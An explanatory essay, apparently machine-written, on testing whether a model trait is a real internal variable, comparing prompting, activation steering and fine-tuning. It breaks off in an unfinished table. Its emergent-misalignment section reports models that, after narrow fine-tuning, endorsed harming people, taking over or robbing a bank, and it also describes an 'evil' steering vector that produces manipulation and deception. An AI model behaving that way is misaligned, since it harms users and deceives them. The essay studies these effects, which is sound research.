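# Testing whether a model trait is a real internal variable: prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning compared

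## Three ways to change a model's trait

Large language models differ in their traits, which are tendencies that show across many of a model's answers, such as flattering users, being warm, or giving way easily in an argument. Developers can strengthen or weaken a trait by putting instructions or examples before the user's question (prompting), adding a vector to the numbers the model computes as it runs (activation steering), or training the model further (fine-tuning). *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods to ways of changing a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes where the path starts, and steering pushes the path aside along the way.

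In outline, a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer reads the current vector, computes a result that also draws on earlier positions, and adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the numbers that a particular text produces inside the model are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine what each layer computes. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, while the activations are computed anew for each text.

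Researchers have applied all three methods to agreeableness, which makes it a convenient example. The trait covers cooperation, trust and empathy, and is one of the Big Five, the personality dimensions that psychologists use most (the others are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism). Suppose a company wants its customer-service model to be more agreeable.

### Prompting

The easiest way to try to change a model's trait is to ask for the change in a prompt. Most services let the operator write a system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's first message. Serapio-García and colleagues showed in 2023 that trait adjectives in a system prompt reliably shift a model's Big Five scores, according to *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025). An operator can also add examples. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM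 Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a prompt with sample questions and answers for all five traits, followed by an instruction to adopt one trait "strongly and clearly" in the next answer.

Researchers call the use of such examples in-context learning, which doesn't change the model's weights. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of how a persona answers yes/no questions. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. Their main personas had darker traits, such as psychopathy and narcissism, so the exact curve may not hold for agreeableness.

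Prompting adds text *p* to the conversation *c*, so the model computes its next token from *p* + *c* instead of *c* alone. The weights stay the same, and the activations change only because the text did. The effect ends when the added text leaves the conversation, and Handa and colleagues note that conflicting instructions or conversational drift can override it sooner. Prompting requires only the ability to send text, so it also works on closed commercial models.

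### Activation steering

Activation steering leaves both the text and the weights alone and changes the residual stream directly. It starts with finding a direction that goes with the trait. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. A second language model takes a description of the trait and writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The target model then answers questions under both. The researcher records the residual stream at a chosen layer during each answer, averages over the tokens, and subtracts the mean of the low-trait answers from the mean of the high-trait ones:

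v = mean(h | high-trait text) − mean(h | low-trait text)

Here h is the residual stream at that layer and v is the steering vector. While the model writes, the researcher adds the vector back in at every new token, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + αv

If activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and high-agreeableness answers averaged (2, 5, 1) while low-agreeableness answers averaged (2, 1, 1), then v would be (0, 4, 0). The subtraction removes what the two sets of text have in common and keeps whatever differs, including differences unrelated to agreeableness. With α = 0.5, steering adds 2 to the second number and leaves the others unchanged.

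A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In Lambert's example of an "evil" vector, the model's advice is slightly less ethical but still mostly helpful at an α of 0.5, includes manipulation and deception at 1.5, and is extreme at 2.5. Nobody has established how far increasing α keeps strengthening the trait, and some research suggests that the effect shrinks again at high values.

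For agreeableness, Handa and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They took existing answers high in the trait, had GPT-4.1 Mini write low-trait counterparts, and recorded activations at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. A search over layers and strengths selected layer 10 and a strength of 100 for agreeableness, and layer 15 for the other four traits. The strength means little by itself because activations vary in size between models and layers, and researchers scale their vectors differently. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) got usable results on a Llama model with strengths of roughly 1 to 8 when they steered a narrow band of layers, but had to stay between about 0.2 and 0.8 when they steered every layer.

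Once the researcher stops adding the vector, the model computes the next token as it did before, although any text it wrote under steering stays in the conversation and acts as a prompt. Steering requires access to the model's activations, because the researcher has to read them to build the vector and change them to apply it. The researcher therefore needs to have the weights on a machine they control or work for the company that does.

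### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the developer resumes training on a set of chosen examples, here questions paired with agreeable answers. Training nudges the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token of those answers. Formally it lowers the loss

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where c is the question, xₜ is the token at position t of the answer, and the sum runs over the whole answer. Nothing in the formula mentions agreeableness. The examples carry the trait, along with everything else they happen to share.

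In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the movement. Take one of the model's weight matrices, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), so that the model computes with

W + BA

The number r is the rank, and it is small compared with d and k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers independently. LoRA at rank 64 trains 524,288, about 3% as many, and can only change W by a matrix of rank 64 or lower. Handa and colleagues used rank 64 on the main matrices of each layer and went through the training examples twice. Their steering vector needed answers at both ends of the trait, but their LoRA training used only the high-trait answers. Direct preference optimisation, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tried, uses pairs of answers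 and trains the model to favour one over the other. They controlled the intensity of the trait through the number of training steps, which gives much less precise control than α.

A fine-tuned model is more agreeable in every conversation, with no added text or vector, until someone trains it again. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model because the adapter is stored separately, but full fine-tuning overwrites the weights, so the developer has to keep a copy to undo it. Ostermann and colleagues also criticize full fine-tuning for needing a lot of data and computing power; LoRA needs less of both. The developer needs either the weights or a company that offers training as a service. Outsiders can fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through such a service, but they cannot access the intermediate versions of the model produced during training, so Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) could not examine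 them in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

### How researchers score a trait

To tell whether any of these methods worked, researchers need a trait score, a number for how strongly the trait shows. They often get it from a judge model, a second language model that grades the answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave a GPT model a situation, the answer under test, and a sample answer from each end of the scale, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Because a judge sees only the text, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) treats judge ratings as estimates of the personality a reader would perceive, and compares two judges in case the choice of judge matters. That choice can matter a lot. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two judge models rate the same 100 texts for misalignment, agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One of the judges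 gave identical scores 94% of the time when run repeatedly, so a judge's consistency with itself is weak evidence that another judge would agree.

A classifier is a smaller program that learns from labelled text to recognise a trait. Handa and colleagues used one that scores each answer on a continuous scale. Classifiers are fast, but their quality varies. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained theirs on human essays labelled high or low for each Big Five trait, and it classified about 61% of unseen essays correctly, compared with about half by guessing. At that accuracy, a shift in the average score over many answers can still be informative, but a single score hardly is.

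The third source is the model's own answer probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues asked "Is the following statement something you would say?", followed by a statement, and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No". For half of the statements, "No" was the answer in character, so a general bias towards "Yes" could not be mistaken for the trait. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) applies the same idea to questions with four options, and averages over two orderings of the options because models tend to favour options in certain positions. These scores are exact numbers and need no judge, but they measure which option a model picks, and a model that picks the agreeable option may not write agreeable letters.

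With any instrument, the informative figure is usually the change from the unmodified model. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that unmodified models already score high on agreeableness, so a modest rise in that trait may reflect little room to increase more than a weak method.

### Emergent misalignment

The other trait that researchers have studied closely with these methods is malice. It is more serious than agreeableness, and it appeared unexpectedly, whereas the developer in the example trained for agreeableness on purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security vulnerability. When they then asked the model about unrelated topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers were malicious. These answers described harming people or taking over, although nothing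 in the training data did. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Even 6% is strange for a model whose extra training consisted of programming exercises.

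In the original study, models fine-tuned on secure code did not turn malicious, which rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. Models fine-tuned on insecure code framed as educational did not turn malicious either, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The misbehaviour spread only when the vulnerable code came without an innocent reason. The vulnerabilities alone were therefore not enough, and the model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would hand over such code.

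*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with a stricter judge, which counted only malicious intent towards humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. It also found the effect after training on bad advice in health, law, car maintenance and other fields. After training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Schreiber and Goldstein also confirmed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. But when they trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, only two showed a clear difference both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

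Fine-tuning is not the only route to it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which a single steering vector was enough to produce broad misalignment, and other work in which in-context examples of bad medical or security advice produced it in 2 to 17% of answers. (Examples of insecure code in the prompt had no such effect.)

On Gemma-2-2B, Handa and colleagues used a classifier to score the agreeableness of the model's text on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.50 with examples in the prompt, 0.44 with a steering vector added at layer 10, and 0.97 with LoRA, which adjusted millions of weights. All three methods may increase the same internal quantity that represents agreeableness, or they may produce agreeable-sounding text by separate routes. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because the classifier evaluates only the text.

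## What it means for a trait to be a real internal variable

When researchers say that a model "has" agreeableness, they may mean that it behaves agreeably, or that one quantity inside it makes it behave that way. The possible meanings can be sorted into four claims, each stronger than the last, and different evidence would refute each one.

1. The trait is a stable pattern in the model's behaviour. This is false if the trait score changes when someone rewords the questions without changing their meaning, or if the score fails to predict what the model does in other tasks.
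2. Different interventions change the same internal quantity. This is false if an agreeable prompt and agreeable training data both raise the score, but the quantity that changes under the prompt stays the same after training.
3. The quantity is a mediator: the interventions produce the trait by changing it. This is false if they work just as well while the researcher holds the quantity fixed.
4. The model had the quantity before anyone intervened, uses it in ordinary conversations, and keeps it apart from related traits. This is false if fine-tuning created the quantity, if blocking it in the unmodified model leaves ordinary answers as agreeable as they were, or if raising it increases extraversion as much as agreeableness.

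An internal variable is a quantity in the model's computation that takes different values and affects what the model does. Claim 3 establishes that a trait is such a variable, but Claim 2 doesn't, because a quantity could change under every intervention without affecting anything.

### Stable behaviour and latent variables

Many reported personality results do not establish even claim 1. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews studies in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological trait. Part of the problem may be that psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people. When one team added detailed scenarios to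 the usual self-descriptions, agreeableness was strongly and negatively related to narcissism and similar traits, as theory predicts.

Stability alone wouldn't be enough. As Lin points out, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, but we learn little about the water from it. The classic account of what else psychologists want from a test is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate and assume shows in test performance. It gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also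 correlate with other people's ratings of tenseness, but not with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

On this view, two different procedures measure the same thing if the network links both to the same construct. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room, although no single instrument measures both. The argument from agreement between prompting, steering and fine-tuning is similar. But Cronbach and Meehl thought that most constructs would not be physiological, so a trait can pass their test without anyone finding a quantity inside the person. Passing the test is strong evidence for claim 1 but doesn't settle the other three.

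Psychologists disagree about whether a construct has to correspond to anything real. The dispute is usually about latent variables, the unobserved quantities that statistical models posit to explain why people's answers to different questions correlate. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) defends realism, the view that the variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. The alternatives treat it as a useful fiction or as another name for the total score. Borsboom and colleagues object that if the variable were only the score, dropping one question from a test would produce a different variable, and no two tests could measure the same trait. They add that a psychologist can be wrong in ranking John above Jane for intelligence only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent.

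Deflationists can reply that latent-variable models fit too easily to prove that anything exists. Borsboom and colleagues themselves recount Wood's 1978 demonstration that when people toss several coins and the researcher treats the tosses as test answers, the results fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly. The deflationary view still has adherents. The personality psychologist William Revelle compared latent variables to the Easter bunny in 2023, according to *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a Replication Index blog post that opposes the deflationary view.

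A deflationist can accept claim 1 without accepting claims 2 to 4, which require something inside the model. Researchers can look for it far more directly in a model than psychologists can in a person.

Prompting, steering and fine-tuning also each start from one model and change it, so they can yield evidence about that model's own workings. Latent-variable models in psychology mostly compare people with one another, which leaves open whether a variable operates within any one person. Borsboom and colleagues held that a variable could cause differences between people without having any causal role within one person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause has to work within the individual, and Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, granted that the objection shows how strong the assumptions of latent-variable models are. Comparisons of many language models leave the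 same question open. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind models' benchmark scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. An "agreeableness factor" across fifty models might likewise reflect which company trained them.

### From carrying information to causing behaviour

Claim 2 is easier to satisfy than it looks. *Use and usability* (2026) ranks the meanings of "representation" by strength. In the weakest sense, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, whether or not the state affects behaviour. A person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense. A quantity in the residual stream that rises with every agreeable prompt could likewise carry information about agreeableness without affecting the model's behaviour. Some agreement between methods is also guaranteed,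 because almost any method that makes agreeable words more likely has to change the activations in the last layer. Once the model has written an agreeable sentence, later activations also reflect that text. A useful test of claim 2 would therefore measure the quantity in earlier layers and before the answer begins.

Claim 3 differs from claim 2 in being causal. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must be independent of Y's other causes. A barometer's needle usually falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. By this standard, a successful prompt shows only that the text affects the trait score. To show that an internal quantity affects the score, a researcher has to change that quantity without changing anything else that matters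 to the score.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns a similar idea into a test. It relies on probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. Suppose that a probe g reads property Z from the activation h, and that the researcher replaces h with a(h). The replacement has to meet two conditions:

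H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe of Z

D(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every plausible probe g′ of any other property

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the probe's answer is, and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The change has to remove information about Z and leave other information alone. If the model then does its task worse, it was using the information about Z. Harding's example is a model that fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". If it can no longer choose between "waves" and "wave" after the change, it may have been using information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but the change could also have scrambled its analysis of the whole sentence. Requiring the change to leave other information alone rules out the second explanation. Harding admits that this condition is demanding, since nobody can check every other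 property. For agreeableness, a researcher would at least want to check the topic, the factual content, and neighbouring traits such as extraversion.

A quantity can mediate all or only part of a prompt's effect. Suppose that an agreeable prompt raises a trait score from 0.40 to 0.90. If the researcher holds the quantity at its unprompted value and the score now reaches only 0.50, four-fifths of the prompt's effect depended on the quantity. If the score still reaches 0.88, almost none of the effect did. The researcher also needs a matched control, because holding a random quantity of the same size fixed might weaken the prompt's effect simply by disrupting the model.

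In practice, a network can encode information that has no causal effect on its behavior. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the networks it examined met several criteria for having concepts but failed the ones about causality. Those networks are old, but a probe that reads a trait accurately is still no evidence for claim 3.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets stricter requirements for beliefs. The internal representation of truth should be accurate, coherent across related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and only some apply to traits. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart, because a model can be wrong about whether a statement is true, but nothing in a customer's question makes "agreeable" the correct setting. Harding's further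 requirement, that a representation be able to misrepresent, has no obvious counterpart for the same reason. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that requirement for representations in general. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes the claims less general. For traits, the second objection matters more, because a trait is by definition a tendency across many answers. A quantity that governs agreeableness only in complaint letters would satisfy Harding's test for that task without being the trait.

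Researchers often don't collect causal evidence of this kind, and some guidance doesn't require it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires removing or editing parts of a model only for claims that the model works like a human mind, not for descriptions of its behaviour. That is reasonable for claim 1, but claims 3 and 4 also need such experiments, even though they don't mention human minds.

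### Variables, vectors and subspaces

It is easy to confuse an internal variable with the steering vector that moves it. Take the earlier example in which activations had three numbers and the steering vector was (0, 4, 0), and suppose that the agreeableness of an answer depends only on the second number. The variable is then

z = w · h, with w = (0, 1, 0)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Steering with (0, 4, 0) at strength α raises z by 4α. So does steering with (3, 4, −2), which points in a noticeably different direction and changes two other numbers as well. Different vectors can thus move the same variable, and there is a proof that steering vectors are not unique. Conversely, one vector can move several variables at once. Comparing the vectors that come out of two methods is therefore a poor test of claim 2. It is better to measure z itself under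 each method.

The variable may also consist of more than one number. For agreeableness, a model could represent cooperation, trust and empathy along separate directions. The trait would then correspond to a subspace, the set of all combinations of those directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the parts of a network that carry content are generally not single neurons or even sets of neurons, so failing to find an "agreeableness neuron" would be only weak evidence that the model has no such variable.

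A direction that separates true from false statements of one kind may fail on another kind. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the researchers added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They also cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. One explanation Marks and Tegmark consider is that models have a separate truth direction for each type of statement and no general one.

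If traits are similar, finding that an agreeable prompt still works after one direction is removed refutes claim 3 only for that direction, because the prompt may act through others. But a researcher can't just keep removing directions until the prompt fails, because removing the whole residual stream would block every prompt, whether or not it involved agreeableness. A fair test compares removing the chosen directions with removing a random subspace of the same size. If blocking the prompt takes ten directions that vary independently in ordinary conversations, "agreeableness" is probably a label for ten separate variables.

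### Four hard cases

Suppose that a classifier's agreeableness score adds up how often a model thanks the user, hedges, and avoids contradiction, and that these habits are unrelated. The total could still be stable, so claim 1 would hold. Borsboom and colleagues compare such totals to socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases someone's status, but the status didn't cause the pay rise. Borsboom (2006) likewise argues that a personality score that merely summarises test answers can't cause those answers. Prompting, steering and fine-tuning could all raise the agreeableness total while changing different things inside the model. If a prompt increased thanking without reducing contradiction, that would show that the score combines separate habits.

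A style marker that the judge model counts as the trait is harder to catch. For example, the judge might give high marks to any answer that opens with "Great question!", and all three methods might make that opening more likely by changing one internal variable that the model already had and normally uses. Blocking the variable would then block the rise in the score. Every test would come out positive, even though the variable mediates the score and not the trait. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with spatial-ability tests, where some of the variation in scores came from a tendency to mark many figures as similar. Researchers can guard against this by deleting the suspected marker from the answers and scoring them again, or by checking whether the model gives in more often in an actual dispute.

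Models can also play a role on request. Cronbach and Meehl warn that if instructions such as "make yourself look good to an employer" swing a test's scores widely, the scores are weak evidence of how a person typically behaves. Lin reports a similar effect of instructions in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months but shifted when a prompt assigned it a character. The model might still have an internal variable for how agreeable the current speaker is supposed to be, whether that speaker is a character in a novel or the assistant itself. That variable could satisfy claims 2 and 3, but claim 4 would depend on whether it also shapes the answers when nobody has asked for a role.

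Fine-tuning may create a variable that the original model didn't have. The new variable would be as real as any other in the fine-tuned model, and blocking it there could remove the trait. But it couldn't explain how a prompt produced the trait in the original model, so prompting and fine-tuning would lead to similar scores through different mechanisms. To check whether the variable existed before fine-tuning, researchers can look for it in the original model and test whether changing it there changes the answers.

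### Computational analogs

Researchers must also decide which trait to look for. Human agreeableness involves feelings that nobody has shown language models to have. Lin proposes looking for a "computational analog", a version of the psychological construct that keeps its theoretical role without assuming a human mechanism. An analog of anxiety might consist of more expressions of uncertainty, negative language and hesitation, with no bodily response to threat. An analog of conscientiousness might be systematic structure and formatting that stays consistent with a goal.

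The proposal removes the unfair requirement that an internal variable for agreeableness involve felt empathy. But Lin's analogs for anxiety and conscientiousness are lists of output features. A single variable may not produce all the features on a list, so each analog could be a composite, like the total of thanks and hedges. Lin's analog of introspection, a model's capacity to monitor, control and accurately report its own activations, is closer to what claims 3 and 4 require because it refers to the inside of the model.

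An analog also needs a definition precise enough for a test to show that it is absent. Lin describes simulations of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a participant is told to give a learner electric shocks. Models with a prompt for high agreeableness refused much earlier than models with no personality prompt, many of them before the learner showed any distress. The prompt produced the opposite of the trait if agreeableness means going along with the person giving instructions, but it may have worked well if agreeableness means concern for others.

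## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Prompting, steering and LoRA all made Gemma-2-2B sound more agreeable. Inferring from this that they act on one internal variable is an argument from coincidence. The classic example is Jean Perrin's 1913 case for the existence of atoms. Perrin cited thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and their results agreed. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought this agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms".

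For a trait, the argument has three premises:

1. Prompting, steering and fine-tuning each raise the trait score.
2. Their errors are unrelated. If one method raises the score without a shared variable, that doesn't make it more likely that the others do too.
3. Without a shared variable, it would be unlikely for all three to raise the score.

Therefore there is probably a shared variable, meaning an internal variable that all three methods change and through which they produce the trait (claims 2 and 3 above). Even if this argument is correct, the model may not use that variable in ordinary conversations.

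Premise 3 depends partly on how easily each method succeeds by itself. According to Wimsatt (1981), *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, if each of m methods goes wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, they all go wrong together with probability pᵐ. If three methods each have a 0.5 chance of raising the score without a shared variable, all three will do so with probability 0.125. If each has a 0.9 chance, that probability rises to 0.73, so their agreement is unsurprising even though their errors are independent.

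Agreement between methods is weaker evidence for traits than it was for atoms. Perrin's measurements could have given any of an enormous range of numbers, so their close agreement was remarkable. A trait score can only rise, fall or stay the same, and the researchers were trying to make it rise.

### The calculation

Wimsatt's formula gives the probability of agreement if there is no shared variable. To get the probability of a shared variable given the agreement, we need Bayes' rule:

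odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | variable) / P(evidence | no variable)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. At 1, the evidence changes nothing.

Suppose the prior probability that a shared variable exists is 0.3, which makes the odds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose also that each method succeeds with probability 0.9 if the variable exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and raises the probability from 0.3 to about 0.44. If the methods are independent, their ratios multiply, so two successes raise the probability to about 0.58. Three successes have a combined ratio of 1.8³ ≈ 5.8 and raise it to about 0.71.

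If the methods are fully dependent, they always succeed or fail together. Once the first succeeds, the second and third are certain to succeed too, so the probability stays at 0.44. If the methods are equally likely to be independent or fully dependent, the probability is 0.53.

The result also depends on the other inputs. With a prior of 0.1, three independent successes raise the probability that the variable exists to only 0.39. The chance of success without the variable matters even more. If that chance is 0.1, three successes raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.997, but if it is 0.8, they raise it only to 0.38. Nobody has measured this chance for any of the three methods.

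### What independence requires

Prompting and steering can provide independent evidence even if a successful prompt makes successful steering more likely. When a shared variable might exist, a successful prompt raises the probability that it does, and therefore that steering will succeed. Stegenga and Menon show that the results' likelihood ratios multiply if the results are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. They call this conditional probabilistic independence, and also require each result to support the hypothesis by itself.

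Stegenga and Menon use an invented murder case to show that it isn't enough for methods to rely on different materials or different physics, though philosophers have often settled for this because it is easier to check. Half the suspects come from the neighbourhood of La Jolla. Of these, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the other suspects. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Finding just a blond hair or just a drop of type A blood at the scene raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. Finding both lowers it to about 0.33, even though hair analysis and blood typing have almost nothing in common.

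Something similar could happen with traits. Without a shared variable, the score might depend on a stock phrase that the judge model rates highly, so that all three methods succeed with probability 0.5 and otherwise all fail. With a shared variable, each method has an independent 10% chance of failing, so all three succeed with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Three successes then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.46, and the probability of the variable is 0.38. That is less than the 0.44 from a single success, because once one method succeeds, the other two are certain to succeed if the stock phrase is responsible, but not if a shared variable is.

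A judge model that scores all three methods is what Stegenga and Menon call an inferential bottleneck, a single doubtful step on which every line of evidence depends. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron and light microscopes saw what they believed was a new structure, the mesosome, inside several species of bacteria. Most later concluded that it was an artifact of how they had prepared the samples. A conclusion that depends on a bottleneck can still be true. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA carries heritable traits between bacteria, and they were right. Critics still had a fair objection, because all six came from the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5% protein without the chemical tests detecting it.

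### Selection by success

The calculation above assumes that researchers tried each method once. In practice, they keep rewriting prompts, searching over layers and steering strengths, or fine-tuning for longer until the score moves.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the researcher tries several settings of each method and reports the best. With the same probabilities of success as before, 0.9 with the variable and 0.5 without, and four independent settings per method, the chance that at least one setting works is 0.9999 with the variable and 0.94 without it. The likelihood ratio for each method falls from 1.8 to 1.07, and three successes raise the probability that the variable exists only from 0.3 to 0.34. With ten settings, they raise it only to 0.301. In practice the evidence weakens less than this, because settings are not independent and neighbouring layers tend to give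 similar results. But testing four layers at a few strengths each already involves more than ten settings.

Fine-tuning has this problem even when a developer trains only once, because training is a search for weight changes that fit the agreeable examples. With enough steps, it will almost always find some, whether or not the model has a variable for agreeableness. The increase in score after LoRA is therefore very weak evidence of a shared variable, even though LoRA had the largest effect of the three methods on Gemma-2-2B.

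Selection can also occur between methods. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, cites William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones, which makes later agreement less informative. A researcher who adjusts the steering strength until the answers resemble prompted ones has calibrated steering against prompting in this way. Readers will also see perfect agreement if someone tries all three methods on ten traits and publishes only the four on which they agreed.

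Tuning makes sense for a company that only wants an agreeable model. Researchers who want evidence about internal variables can fix the settings in advance or report the share of settings that worked. They can also run the same search with a matched control, such as random directions of equal size. If the best of twenty random directions raises agreeableness nearly as much as the best of twenty trait vectors, the search explains most of the effect. A large gap would show that the trait vector's direction matters, but not that prompting acts through it. Researchers can also tune on one outcome and test on another, for example by choosing the strength that gives the best questionnaire score and then checking whether the model gives way in a dispute.

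Some kinds of agreement are guaranteed even without tuning. The average trait score is

S = Σ P(y | c) f(y)

where c is the conversation, y is a possible answer, f(y) is the score that the judge gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. With the questions and the judge fixed, S can rise only if the probabilities P(y | c) change, and agreeable answers must gain at the expense of disagreeable ones. Every successful method therefore makes agreeable answers more likely, with or without a shared variable, and finding this under all three methods has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

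A model can score higher by thanking people, apologising or conceding points, so methods that all raise the score need not change the same behaviours. If a prompt, a steering vector and fine-tuning all produced more concessions but no more apologies, that would be better evidence than three higher scores, because it would be more surprising.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists have a standard way to examine such details. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) recommends measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Different methods should agree about the same trait (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). Measuring a single trait isn't enough because every test is a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait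 and the method.

In this invented example, 100 people fill in a questionnaire about themselves, and their friends rate them. The numbers are correlations across people. Those in brackets are correlations between a measure and a repeat of itself.

| | Agreeableness, self | Extraversion, self | Agreeableness, friends | Extraversion, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, self | (0.90) | | | |
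| Extraversion, self | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Agreeableness, friends | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Extraversion, friends | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.87) |

The correlations for the same trait under different methods are 0.60 and 0.55. Campbell and Fiske require these to be clearly above zero and to exceed the correlations between different traits under different methods, here 0.20 and 0.15. A harder requirement is that they exceed the correlations between different traits under the same method, here 0.45 and 0.40. This example meets all three requirements. (A fourth, that traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.) The two traits correlate at 0.40 or more within a method but at 0.20 or less across methods. This difference is a sign of method effects, which might arise because some people describe everyone favourably.

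Real data often looked much worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while two different measures of courtesy correlated at 0.13. The classmates' general opinion of each child seems to have influenced every rating. A judge model could have the same fault if it rated any pleasant answer as agreeable, extraverted and conscientious.

Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, and agreement between very different ones shows validity. Two wordings of an agreeableness prompt are similar methods, so their agreement mostly shows reliability. A prompt and a fine-tuning run differ more, though how much is an empirical question.

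In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) adapt the matrix to language models. Their "methods" are ways of varying the input, such as paraphrasing a question, translating it or extending the conversation. They split each observed shift in the model's answers into a part due to the trait, a part due to the method, and random error. If answers change a lot under translation but hardly at all under paraphrase, they attribute the instability to translation rather than to the model in general. None of these methods edits the model's activations or weights directly, so the scheme needs some changes to cover steering and fine-tuning.

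The main change is that a prompt or a steering vector doesn't measure a trait but tries to alter it. Each row of the matrix can therefore be an intervention aimed at one trait, and each column the resulting change in one trait score. These numbers are invented too, and assume that the researcher has already subtracted the effect of a matched control:

| Intervention | Change in agreeableness | Change in extraversion |
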